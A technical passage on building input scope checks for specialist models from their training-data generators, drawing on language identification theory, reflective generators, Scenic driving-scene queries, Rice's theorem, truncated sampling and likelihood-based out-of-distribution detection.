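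Karbasi and colleagues apply this theory to errors in language models. In their setup, the unknown language K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements that a language model can produce. A detector sees examples from K, can query the language model, and must eventually decide correctly whether G lies inside K. They prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections that allow identification. If identification is possible, a detector can identify K and then go through all statements in order, looking for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, if detection is possible, a learner can identify K by running the detector on each candidate as though it were the language model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some statement in K, and the detector rules out those that contain all of K and other statements too.

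The theorem applies directly to scope checks if K is the generator's support and G is the check's accepted set. The detector must then decide whether the check accepts anything the generator could not have produced. For most collections of possible generators, no method can decide this reliably from samples alone, even with unlimited data and computing time. The result concerns examples presented in a worst-case order, but Karbasi and colleagues say it carries over to randomly drawn examples.

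Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection when labelled examples from outside K are also available. Their method is simple. It reports an error as soon as it finds a statement in G that is labelled false, and reports none until then. A reported error is conclusive, but a report of no error may only mean that the method has not yet seen a false statement that G contains. For A and B, the code can supply any number of these labelled examples.

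Producing valid strings in a language is easier than determining exactly which strings belong to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new strings that belong to the true language, though these may come from an increasingly sparse part of it. A check that accepted only such a part would have high exclusion but could have very low coverage, and its developer wouldn't know when the check had become reliable.

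Extra information about how each sample arose can also make identification possible. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach a colour to every prefix of each string, using a colouring chosen separately for each candidate language. They prove that k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection of languages over a k-symbol alphabet identifiable, so 17 are enough for the 16-symbol alphabet. The colourings are chosen so that whenever one candidate lies inside another, at least one string in the smaller candidate has different colours under the two. At least one string shared by A₂₃ and A would therefore have different colours under each.

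The learner must be given every candidate's colouring in advance, and the proof does not show that learning is fast. A log of the generator's internal states is closer to what a developer could record, and Charikar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a full trace of a machine's states also makes identification possible. Such traces can be much longer than the strings.

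## Building a scope check from the generator's code

A developer who has the generator's code can often check an input by reconstructing the random choices that would produce it. To write 37+58, generator A must draw a 3, choose to add another digit, draw a 7, choose to stop, write the plus sign, and then do the same for 5 and 8. Those choices are a seed for the string, so the string is in the support. For 7−5, the reconstruction fails at the second character because A always writes a plus sign after its first number.

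Generators A and B are simple enough for a developer to write their backward versions by hand. For larger generators, programming languages researchers have found ways to derive both the generator and its backward version from a single program. They developed these methods for property-based testing, in which a generator feeds random inputs to software and a tool checks that the results have some required property.

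### Separating the choices from the construction

*Parsing Randomness* (Goldstein and Pierce, 2022) starts from the observation, folklore among programmers, that a generator turns a series of random choices into a data structure, much as a parser does with a series of characters. At least two testing libraries, Hypothesis and Crowbar, already implement generators as parsers of random bits.

Their first example generates binary trees. Each node holds "true" or "false" and has two branches, each of which is either another node or an empty leaf. The generator flips a coin to choose between a leaf and a node. If it chooses a node, it flips again to choose the value, then builds the left and right branches the same way, up to a maximum height. If l, n, t and f stand for leaf, node, true and false, the choices ntll produce a single "true" node with two leaves.

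A *free generator* is a data structure that records this recipe but leaves open where the choices come from. At each choice it lists the options, each with a label. Software can interpret the structure in three ways:

- **As a generator**, it picks an option at random each time and returns the finished tree.
- **As a parser**, it takes a string of labels such as ntll, follows them and returns the tree, or fails if a label is not among the options.
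- **As a choice distribution**, it picks options at random but returns only their labels.

Goldstein and Pierce prove that drawing labels from the choice distribution and giving them to the parser produces the same distribution of trees as the generator. The choice distribution therefore corresponds to the random seed z, and the parser to the function G.

Their proof covers finite "applicative" generators, in which the value drawn in one part can't affect how the generator builds another. They expected most of the theory to extend to "monadic" generators, which allow such dependence, and the factoring theorem does.

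The parser turns a seed into an input, but a scope check has to work from the input back to the seed. This is easy for simple trees, because traversing the finished tree recovers the choices that produced it. Goldstein and Pierce left to future work a general method for running free generators backwards.

### Recovering the seed

*Reflecting on Random Generation* (Goldstein, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) presents *reflective generators*, which recover choices that could have produced a given value, even if nobody recorded the run that created it. The paper lists checking as one use of these generators.

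The slides by Xia, Frohlich and colleagues, *The Monadic Profunctor Paradigm of Bidirectional Programming*, build a reflective generator for binary search trees. In such a tree, every number in a node's left branch is smaller than the node's own number, and every number in its right branch is larger. The ordinary generator takes a lowest and a highest permitted number, lo and hi, and works as follows:

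1. If lo is greater than hi, return a leaf.
2. Otherwise, return a leaf with probability 1/6, or continue with probability 5/6.
3. Draw a number x uniformly from lo to hi.
4. Build the left branch by the same procedure, with numbers from lo to x − 1.
5. Build the right branch by the same procedure, with numbers from x + 1 to hi.
6. Return a node with x and the two branches.

To make this reversible, the programmer annotates each step with the part of the finished tree it produces. Step 3 produces the number at the top, step 4 the left branch and step 5 the right branch. A step that returns a leaf matches only a leaf.

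Suppose the permitted numbers are 1 to 10, and the input is a tree with 5 at the top and 3 on its left. The top is a node and 5 is in range, so the first two choices were "node" and 5. The left branch must use numbers from 1 to 4, and it is a node with 3, so the next two choices were "node" and 3. Both branches of the 3 are leaves, and so is the right branch of the 5. The recovered seed is node, 5, node, 3, leaf, leaf, leaf.

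If we replace the 3 with a 6, the check rejects the tree, because the left branch must still use numbers from 1 to 4 and no choice could have put a 6 there. Xia and colleagues show their checker rejecting this tree. The check visits each node at most once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

Such a check can exclude many inputs. For example, there are 10⁵ ways to fill a five-node tree of any given shape with numbers from 1 to 10. A search tree needs five different numbers, and only one arrangement of them is valid for that shape. There are 252 ways to choose five numbers from ten, so the check accepts 0.25 per cent of all such trees, which corresponds to 8.6 bits.

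When only one seed produces an input, as is the case here, the recovered seed also gives the input's exact probability. The tree with 5 and 3 has probability (5/6)² × (1/10) × (1/4) × (1/6)³, or about one in 12,400. A developer could log this probability for accepted inputs to see how often users send inputs that were rare in the specialist's training data.

Mistakes in the annotations could make the check wrong. To prevent wrong acceptances, the check can rerun the ordinary generator on the recovered seed and accept the input only if the output matches it. The check then never accepts anything outside the generator's support, however bad the annotations are. It could still wrongly reject inputs, so the developer can draw fresh samples from the generator and test whether the check accepts them all. If 3,000 samples all pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of the generator's output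 that the check wrongly rejects is about 0.1 per cent.

### Generators that are hard to reverse

The annotations for search trees are easy to write because every choice is visible in the finished tree. Other generators discard some of their choices. Suppose a generator draws two whole numbers and outputs only their sum. Given 95, the backward run has to propose a first number, although the output doesn't contain one. Any pair that adds up to 95 works, so the programmer can write a rule that always proposes 0 and 95.

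If the generator instead draws two large prime numbers and outputs their product, the rule has to factor the product, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The generators of satisfiable formulas and of pseudorandom strings also discard choices that are hard to recover.

Reflective generators organise the backward run, but the programmer must still supply a rule for each step, so a hard membership problem remains hard. The approach works well when the output contains the generator's choices or when a short calculation can recover them.

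### Writing the check first

A developer can also write the check first and derive the generator from it. For search trees, the check could be a recursive definition. A leaf is always valid. A node is valid for the range lo to hi if its number x is in the range, its left branch is valid for lo to x − 1, and its right branch is valid for x + 1 to hi. Each condition translates into an instruction. "x is in the range" becomes "draw x from the range", and "the left branch is valid" becomes "generate a valid left branch". The result is the generator from the slides, except for its probabilities.

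*The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses search trees to introduce the general problem. Testing whether a search tree stays valid after a number is inserted requires a supply of valid trees. The paper's tool, Palamedes, synthesises generators automatically. An earlier version of the paper (Goldstein, 2025) describes Palamedes as a library for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, that searches for a generator with Lean's standard proof-search tactics. Improvements in Lean's automation should therefore help Palamedes too.

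The simplest way to build a generator from a test is to produce candidates with a basic generator and discard those that fail. The scope check then confirms that the basic generator could have produced the input and runs the same test on it.

The filter for satisfiable formulas was difficult to check because it used values that the output doesn't contain. If a filter uses only the output, the scope check can rerun it with the same amount of computation. For instance, a developer who wants only solvable puzzles could have the generator write each puzzle together with its solution. The check can then verify the solution, though users would have to supply one.

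Discarding candidates can waste a lot of computing time. Goldstein and Pierce tested an alternative, Choice Gradient Sampling, which samples some completions of each possible next choice and favours the choices that lead to valid results more often. They ran both methods for one minute on four kinds of structure and counted the distinct valid examples, averaged over ten runs.

| Required property | Generate and discard | Choice Gradient Sampling | Ratio |
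|---|---|---|---|
| Valid search tree | 9,729 | 22,349 | 2.3 |
| Sorted list | 6,587 | 58,656 | 8.9 |
| Balanced search tree with correct stored heights | 156 | 220 | 1.4 |
| Small program without type errors | 105,602 | 297,703 | 2.8 |

The gain was smallest for balanced trees because they are so rare that most samples contained none, which left the method with nothing to guide it. The examples it found were also slightly less varied than those from discarding. Writing the check first guarantees a usable check, but the developer may have trouble producing enough training data.

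### Driving scenes as programs

The fullest application of a membership test to real data comes from research on self-driving cars. Developers want to know whether a vision system that fails on a simulated scene would also fail on a similar real one. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search a collection of real images for matching scenes. They describe the kind of scene with a program in Scenic, a language for generating random driving scenes, and their algorithm determines which of the real scenes that program could have generated.

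The algorithm works on labels, each of which lists the objects in an image and their features, such as position, heading and type. The paper first states the problem as P0, which is to decide whether a given label l is in the support of a given program P. This is the membership question for a scope check.

P0 is too strict for their purpose because a real label may leave out features that the program specifies, such as the colour of a car, or contain extra objects, such as a third car in a scene that needs only two. They relax it to P1. A label l matches P if P can generate some label l′ whose objects can each be paired with a different object in l, so that paired objects agree on all the features that both labels include.

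The relaxation makes sense for a search but weakens a scope check. Under P1, a program that generates only scenes with two cars also matches a scene with those two cars and a crowd of pedestrians, even though a specialist trained on the program's output had no pedestrians in its training data. A scope check should require an exact match, with no extra objects, which Kim and colleagues say takes only trivial changes to the algorithm.

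#### Turning a program into constraints

One of their examples places a camera car on a road and a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead of it, outside any intersection. The algorithm checks a label against this program in five steps:

1. It extracts from the program an expression for each feature, such as the second car's position.
2. It sorts the features so that each comes after those it depends on. The second car's position depends on the camera car's position and heading, so it comes later.
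3. It translates the first expression into a formula and adds the value from the label. For the camera car, the formula states that the point (x, y) is on the road and that x and y have the labelled values.
4. It gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values of the unknowns make a formula true. If none do, the label does not match. Otherwise the algorithm replaces the expression with the labelled value and goes on to the next feature.
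5. When every feature has passed, it tests the program's explicit requirements, here that the second car is not in an intersection.

Suppose the camera car is at (0, 0), facing along the y-axis, and treat both cars as points. If the second car is at (0, 7), the solver has to find a distance d between 4 and 10 such that (0, d) = (0, 7), and d = 7 works. If the second car is at (0, 12), no permitted distance works, so the label fails.

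The second car would also fail at (0.1, 7), ten centimetres to one side, because the program only places it directly ahead. Real labels would almost never match such a program, so the programmer has to allow some variation. In a scenario with two cars in each direction, Kim and colleagues let one car be up to a metre to either side of a point ahead and up to 15 degrees off the road's direction.

The bounds depend on the kind of slack. If a distance is drawn uniformly from 1 to 3 metres, the solver gets two bounds. If it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the solver gets none, because a normal distribution gives every distance a density above zero, so even a car 50 metres away would pass. One normally distributed noise term can therefore make the check vacuous for that feature, even though nearly all the generated values lie within a few tenths of a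 metre of each other. Cutting off the tails of the distribution restores the bounds.

Sometimes a program draws a value that never appears in the label. For example, a program might pick a random spot on the kerb and place two cars relative to it. The algorithm can't check the cars one at a time, because each might fit a different spot. Instead, it puts both cars in the same formula, and the solver searches for a spot that fits both. The solver replaces the annotations that a programmer would write in a reflective generator.

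#### What the translation leaves out

The method handles a large part of Scenic, including 26 ways to specify a position or heading. Scenic programs can contain ordinary Python code, but the translation excludes arbitrary Python and imported Python libraries. Such code could compute anything, so there is no general way to turn it into a formula of this kind. The translation also excludes two operators for following the direction of a road, and requirements that mention features missing from the label.

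Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "yes" exactly when the label matches, provided the solver is correct. The formulas contain trigonometric functions, which make the problem undecidable in general. The solver they use, dReal, can prove that a formula has no solution, but the solutions it reports may satisfy the formula only approximately. A check built on it could therefore accept a few labels just outside the support.

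#### Results on real images

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. All came from Boston and showed at most four objects. Three people also searched the images for each of five scenarios, and the researchers kept only the matches all three agreed on.

| Scenario | Matches agreed by three people | Matches found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
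| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing towards or across the camera car's path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Two cars in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the three people had agreed on, and 20 more. The researchers inspected these and judged that 12 were correct matches the people had missed. The other 8, all in the pedestrian scenario, were false matches caused by wrong labels. In one case, the label placed a pedestrian in an intersection when the image showed them on a nearby pavement. If no further matches went unnoticed, about 650 images did not fit the pedestrian scenario, and the algorithm excluded 98.8 per cent of them.

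The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, or roughly 0.6 to 3.4 seconds per image. It must have taken at least 68 minutes for all five scenarios, while a person needed about an hour. The algorithm therefore saved labour and found more matches, but it was no faster. A few seconds per input could also be too slow for a scope check on a busy service.

Scenes with many objects take much longer. If the algorithm is given which labelled object corresponds to which object in the program, its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of objects. Otherwise, it may have to try every pairing, and the time grows exponentially. With eight objects on each side there are 8! = 40,320 pairings. The algorithm skips any pairing that extends a partial one it has already ruled out, but the running time still grows exponentially.

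This is a particular problem for a scope check, because the algorithm can stop at the first pairing that works but must rule out every pairing before it rejects. Out-of-scope inputs can therefore take the longest. A developer who sets a time limit has to decide whether to accept or reject inputs that exceed it. Rejecting them lowers coverage, and accepting them gives anyone who can send a crowded scene a way to bypass the check.

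### Scenes that change over time

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video. Each label covers a series of moments and records what every object is doing, such as following its lane or changing lanes. The algorithm uses the 2021 method to check the first moment, then translates each object's programmed behaviour into a finite-state machine and checks the remaining moments step by step.

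In their main example, a car follows its lane until it comes within some distance of a stationary car, then changes lanes. The program draws that distance at random from 1 to 15 metres, and the label doesn't record it. At 20 metres, the car can only be following its lane. At 10 metres, it could be doing either, depending on the draw, so the algorithm keeps both possibilities. It then deletes those that don't match the label. If no possibility remains for some object, the program could not have produced the sequence. A label that showed the car changing lanes at 20 metres, for example, would leave no possibility for the car.

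The supported language had to exclude programs that assign values to variables, so that each behaviour depends only on the current situation and the algorithm doesn't need to track the past. For example, the language cannot express a driver who waits for three cars to pass before turning, because counting the cars would require updating a variable.

A match also needs to hold for only a chosen number of consecutive moments. This works for finding short events in long recordings, but a scope check should cover the whole sequence because the specialist will process all of it.

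Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 nuScenes videos, five for each of four scenarios. It was right on 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two vision-language models from 2024. The comparison is uneven because the algorithm received labels, while the models had to work from the images and identify the right objects themselves. Newer models may well do better. The algorithm took 0.06 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to produce the labels.

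The researchers traced the algorithm's errors to wrong labels, as in 2021. This time the labels for behaviour came from a machine-learning model. In one video, the model labelled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn, although the car only turned left. The algorithm's running time grew roughly linearly with the length of the sequence but exponentially with the number of objects, and searches with eight objects reached a ten-second limit.

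### From raw input to description

Both Scenic methods check a description of the scene, which something else has to produce from the camera's images. For nuScenes, most of this work was done before the algorithm ran. A deployed specialist would need a labelling step for every new input, and the scope check would be only as reliable as that step.

A simple bound shows how the two are related. Suppose the correct description of every input in the reference set R lies outside the check's accepted set, and the labelling step gives a wrong description for a share e of R. The check rejects every input with a correct description, so

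exclusion ≥ 1 − e.

Exclusion can be higher, because many wrong descriptions will also fail the check. But e is the error rate on out-of-scope inputs, and a learned labelling model may make more mistakes on those than on its training and test data. The developer has to measure e on the reference set, which brings back some of the uncertainty that an exact membership test was supposed to remove.

A correct description can also be incomplete. The nuScenes labels in the 2021 experiment contained only positions, headings and object types. A flooded road and a dry one can have the same label, so no check on these labels can distinguish them, even if the specialist was trained only on dry roads. The bound does not cover such cases, because the flooded scene's correct description may lie inside the accepted set.

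The developer could try to avoid descriptions by defining the support as the set of images the simulator can render. Almost no real photograph would match a rendered image pixel for pixel, so an exact check would reject nearly everything users need.

For some tasks, it is better to give the specialist the description instead of the raw input. The check then covers exactly what the specialist receives. If a road is flooded, the water can't directly affect the specialist's output, because the description contains no information about water. Mistakes in the labelling step can still produce wrong answers. If a converter turns "take 58 from 37" into 37+58, the scope check for generator A accepts the string and the specialist correctly returns 95, but the user asked for a subtraction.

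The gap is easier to manage when the converter is a short program. For the users who end one request in ten with an equals sign, a rule that deletes it raises the coverage of A's check from 90 to 100 per cent. The developer can still state exactly which strings the combined system accepts, namely sums of two numbers with or without a final equals sign. With a learned converter, the developer usually has no such description and has to estimate exclusion by testing.

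## Why program and general-text generators accept almost every input

Deriving a scope check from a generator's code is only worth the effort if there are enough inputs the generator cannot produce. The check can end up accepting all or nearly all inputs when the generator runs arbitrary programs, outputs programs, adds unbounded noise, or is a language model.

### Arbitrary programs

Generator C can print any string over its alphabet, because for every string there is a program that contains it and prints it. In Python, a string of n symbols needs a program of at most n + 9 characters, so `print("37+58")` takes 14. Suppose C draws the program's text one character at a time from 100 characters and flips a fair coin after each to decide whether to stop. It then produces 37+58 with a probability of at least (1/200)¹⁴, or about one in 10³². Limiting the running time has little effect, since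 such programs finish almost at once.

C's support is the union of the supports of all programs. The same problem is much milder for a developer who trains on a fixed list of m generators. If each generator can produce at most N strings of a given length, the whole list can produce at most m × N, so the combined check is at most log₂ m bits weaker than a check that accepts N strings. For 500 generators, the loss is at most about 9 bits, but it has no such bound for a generator that draws from all programs.

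A single program can have a narrow support even when no algorithm can decide membership in it. The earlier generator that outputs the text of programs that stop is an example. The developer still has more options with that generator than with C. They could run each submitted program for up to a million steps and accept it if it stops. This check accepts only programs in the support, but it wrongly rejects those that take longer to stop.

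### Programs as inputs

Some specialist models take programs as inputs, for example to find bugs or predict running times. A generator for such a model might write random well-formed programs, and a parser can then quickly check whether the generator could have produced a given input. One unmatched bracket is enough to fail, so the parser rejects nearly all random text, and the check looks strong when tested on it.

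But the developer might want the specialist to handle only programs that sort lists. The parser accepts every well-formed program, so it excludes none of the working programs written for other purposes. To exclude them, the developer would need to test what a program does.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general test of this kind. If a property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

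No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program sorts lists. Suppose an algorithm S could. To find out whether some program Q stops, we could write a new program that takes a list, runs Q, ignores Q's output, and then sorts the list. The new program sorts every list if Q stops and never returns anything if Q runs forever. Running S on the new program would therefore show whether Q stops, so S could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

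The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also does not rule out a test that is right about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. For instance, a developer could accept only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they sort, but this would reject many sorting programs that lack such a proof.

A narrow generator avoids the problem differently, because a check can compare programs with a short list of templates. If the generator produces ten known sorting programs with random variable names, the check needs only ten templates, and every program it accepts will sort. It will also reject correct sorting programs that match none of the templates. Rice's theorem becomes an obstacle when the developer wants the check to accept every program with the right behaviour, however it is written.

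### Noise without a limit

Generators of images or measurements often add random noise so that the training data look less artificial. If g(z) is the clean image for seed z and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the density of an image x is

p(x) = ∫ p(z) N(x; g(z), σ²I) dz,

where N is the normal density centred on the clean image. That density is positive everywhere, so p(x) is too, and the support contains every possible image.

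A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the generator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 to a clean image. An image that differs from the clean one by 0.3 in every value then has a density about 10^600,000 times lower than the peak. An exact membership test still has to accept it, because the density is above zero.

Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes its density positive over all images, although it seems reasonable to assume that the two have separate supports without the noise.

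Cutting off the tails fixes this, as it did for the distances between cars. With a cut at six standard deviations, every value must lie within 0.06 of its value in the clean image. The generator redraws a value in only about one image in 165,000, so the training data hardly change. If there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ clean images, the support excludes at least 9,300 bits of uniformly random images. The developer still needs a practical way to find the right clean image, and, as with strings, we can learn little about neighbouring tasks from the bit count.

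Another option is to check a description of the image, because the set of permitted descriptions can stay small even when every image is possible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier trained separate networks to detect a traffic sign's type, colour and shape, then added rules such as "a stop sign is a red octagon". The rules permit 43 of the 1,720 combinations, one per sign type, which excludes 5.3 bits. A similar system for photographs of primates permits 16 of 2,048 combinations, which excludes 7 bits.

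On traffic signs, the rules combined with the networks' confidence scores outperformed the standard detectors in the comparison. On primates, the rule-based versions beat chance but often did worse than other methods, partly because the networks made mistakes. The network for the primate's class was wrong on 18.6 per cent of all in-scope photographs, but on 46.8 per cent of the in-scope photographs that the system rejected. Adding a rule can never make the system accept more, and adding a network creates another chance of error. Kirchheim and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that keeps growing in this way will tend to reject everything, including inputs that are in scope.

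### Language models and truncated sampling

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score sᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A softmax gives every token a positive probability because an exponential is never zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token that scores 30 points below the best one still has a probability of at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text that can be built from the vocabulary is in the generator's support.

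Developers do use such generators to train specialists. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Simula. A model breaks the subject into categories, samples a combination such as "house cat, poem, travel enthusiast", and turns it into a prompt, in this case for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. A model then writes the text, and a critic model checks it against the requirements. The system discards or revises texts that fail.

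The critic probably improves the data a lot, but it does not necessarily narrow the support. If the critic's verdict is also sampled from a softmax, every text has some chance of passing. With a deterministic critic, the support is every text the critic would pass for at least one available prompt, and a scope check would have to search for that prompt. Davidson and colleagues want a record of the ingredients behind each example, but like a stored seed, this only helps with training examples.

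Two common sampling methods set some token probabilities back to zero. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. If five tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 per cent, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, and nucleus sampling at 90 per cent keeps the first three. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add to one.

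If the prompt is fixed, the developer can easily check membership by running the model over the submitted text once and testing whether the sampler would have kept each token at its position. With k = 50 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the sampler permits at most one token in a thousand at each step, so the check excludes at least 199 bits for texts of 20 tokens.

Truncation can greatly reduce coverage, since a single unusual token is enough to get a text rejected. If the kept tokens hold 95 per cent of the probability at each step, the truncated sampler can produce only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the 20-token texts that the model writes without truncation. Keeping 99.9 per cent raises this to 98 per cent but admits many more tokens.

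All of this assumes one prompt. Allowing a fixed list of 10,000 prompts reduces the 199 bits by at most 13.3, by the same argument as for a list of generators. If any prompt is allowed, the support is the union over all possible prompts, including those that ask the model to repeat a given text. A capable model will usually make each token of that text the most probable next token, so it can still produce the text under top-k sampling with k = 1. The prompt then serves the same purpose as a C program that prints a fixed string. In a system like Simula, where a model writes the prompts, the developer must also truncate the sampling in that step to keep the set of prompts limited.

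### Translating one problem into another

Even a check that rejects many inputs because of their form may do little to limit what people can use the specialist for, because questions in one form can sometimes be translated into another. In complexity theory, a *reduction* from problem Q to problem L is an efficient translation of each question in Q into a question in L with the same yes-or-no answer. If L is NP-complete, every problem in NP has a reduction to L.

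Consider a specialist that takes a logical formula and finds values that make it true. Its scope check is a parser for formulas. An organiser has two talks by the same speaker and two time slots, morning and afternoon. Let p mean "the first talk is in the morning" and q mean "the second talk is in the morning". The formula

(p or q) and not (p and q)

is true exactly when the talks are in different slots. The specialist might return "p true, q false", which is a timetable.

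The same formula could mean that exactly one of two switches is on. A scope check receives only the formula, so it must give both users the same verdict. More computing power would not help, because the input contains no information about the users' purposes.

Translations of larger problems can also be short. Suppose a map must be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. The translation uses one variable for each pair of region and colour. One condition per region requires it to have a colour, and three conditions per border prevent the two sides from sharing one. A map with 50 regions and 120 borders needs 150 variables and 410 conditions. The resulting formula is ordinary input for a formula-solving specialist, even if its developer never thought about maps.

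A specialist model that predicts what arbitrary programs print is even more general, because any computation can be written as a program. Requiring its inputs to be well-formed programs therefore doesn't limit which computations it can be used for.

Narrow forms also allow some translation. A user who wants 95 − 58 can replace 58 with 100 − 58 = 42, ask A's specialist for 95 + 42, and drop the leading 1 from the answer, 137, to get 37. A's check correctly accepts the request, but the specialist still performs only one addition. A user who translates a problem this way gains at most the work the specialist does beyond the translation, which is little for one addition and potentially a lot for an NP-complete problem.

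The argument is limited because someone has to know a translation and carry it out, and the specialist has to solve the result. Theorems about reductions assume a solver that is right on every formula. A model trained on random formulas may fail on formulas that encode timetables or maps, because they look nothing like its training data. Passing the check shows only that a translated problem has the right form, not that the model will answer it correctly.

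With a universal generator, this last limit is weaker in theory. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* presents Li and Vitányi's proof that solving a problem well on average is as hard as solving it in every case when each string x has probability 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If a method fails on some inputs of length n, the first such input in alphabetical order has a short description, "the first input of length n on which this method fails", and therefore a relatively high probability. A method with a low enough error rate can't fail on that input, so it can't fail on any input of that length. Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly, and no trained model is known to come near the required error rate.

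### Adding a probability threshold

One could object that membership is the wrong test for such generators. A C program can print ))==(, but C programs rarely do, so the developer could accept an input only if its probability under the generator exceeds some threshold.

The developer first has to calculate that probability, which is the sum over every seed that produces the input. For generator A there is one such seed, and the sum has one term. For the generator of satisfiable formulas, each formula has one seed for every choice of values that makes it true. Except for the fixed formula "p", its probability is

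P(formula) = (probability of drawing it) × (share of value choices that make it true).

For "(p or q) and not p", the share of true/false choices that work is 1/4. In general, finding the exact share requires counting all the choices that work, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Random trials give a good estimate when the share is large but are of little use when it is tiny.

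For C, the sum runs over every program that prints the input. A computer can add the terms for programs that have finished, but others still running might print the input later, so its total is only a lower bound. It can eventually confirm that an input passes the threshold, but it may never be able to confirm that an input fails.

Some neural generator architectures allow exact calculation of the density they assign to an input, usually called its likelihood, but this density is hard even to approximate for generative adversarial networks.

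### What happened with image models

In the best-known test of likelihood thresholds, a model surprisingly gave higher average likelihoods to images from a dataset it wasn't trained on than to test images from its own dataset. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a model whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, and the house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image.

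A threshold low enough to accept most of the CIFAR-10 test images would therefore have accepted the house numbers too. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

One explanation involves typicality, which earlier came up with the bell-shaped distribution whose densest point is far from almost all of its samples. The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, despite the high likelihood it gave them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood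 is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test compares the average of −log p(x) with the model's entropy H, which is the average over its own outputs, and accepts the batch if

| average of −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged all batches of ten house-number images but only 42 per cent of batches of two. That is a problem for a scope check, which normally has to judge one input at a time. Even with batches of 150 images, the test flagged only about 20 per cent of those from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs. A Glow model trained on faces gave almost the same likelihoods to faces and to CIFAR images, so no test on likelihood could separate them reliably.

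Nalisnick and colleagues also state that the logarithm of the typical set's size is at most M(H + ε), and that a larger set is more likely to contain the typical outputs of some other source. A more expressive generator usually has higher entropy, so expressiveness weakens a typicality test for much the same reason that it weakens a membership test.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several corrections that other researchers tried in 2019 and 2020, including dividing by the likelihood under a background model and adjusting for an image's complexity. It notes that these methods still base each decision on one or a few numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the anomaly is strongest when the training data are more complex than the unfamiliar data, and that partly trained models often detect unfamiliar data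 better than fully trained ones. Network training is probably not the whole explanation, since *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* found that even a simple multivariate normal distribution can reproduce the failures.

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), which ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that different networks implied. Smooth, plain images ranked highest almost every time. The rankings from four networks correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 with how well JPEG compresses each image.

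Lu and colleagues then retrained some networks on a single photograph, the one to which the original networks had assigned the lowest likelihood. Glow's new ranking of the test images still correlated at 0.84 or more with its original ranking, even though it was retrained on only one complex image and no simple ones. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.13, and DINOv2 showed no clear bias toward simple images at CIFAR-10's low resolution. When they applied a compression-based correction to Glow's density, the corrected ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG compressibility. They conclude that such corrections can improve detection while leaving the underlying bias largely intact.

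Lu and colleagues also tested the 2018 paper's explanation that the unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods because their variance was smaller. Adding a very small amount of noise to the house-number images raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the noisy images had a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, so variance alone cannot explain the effect.

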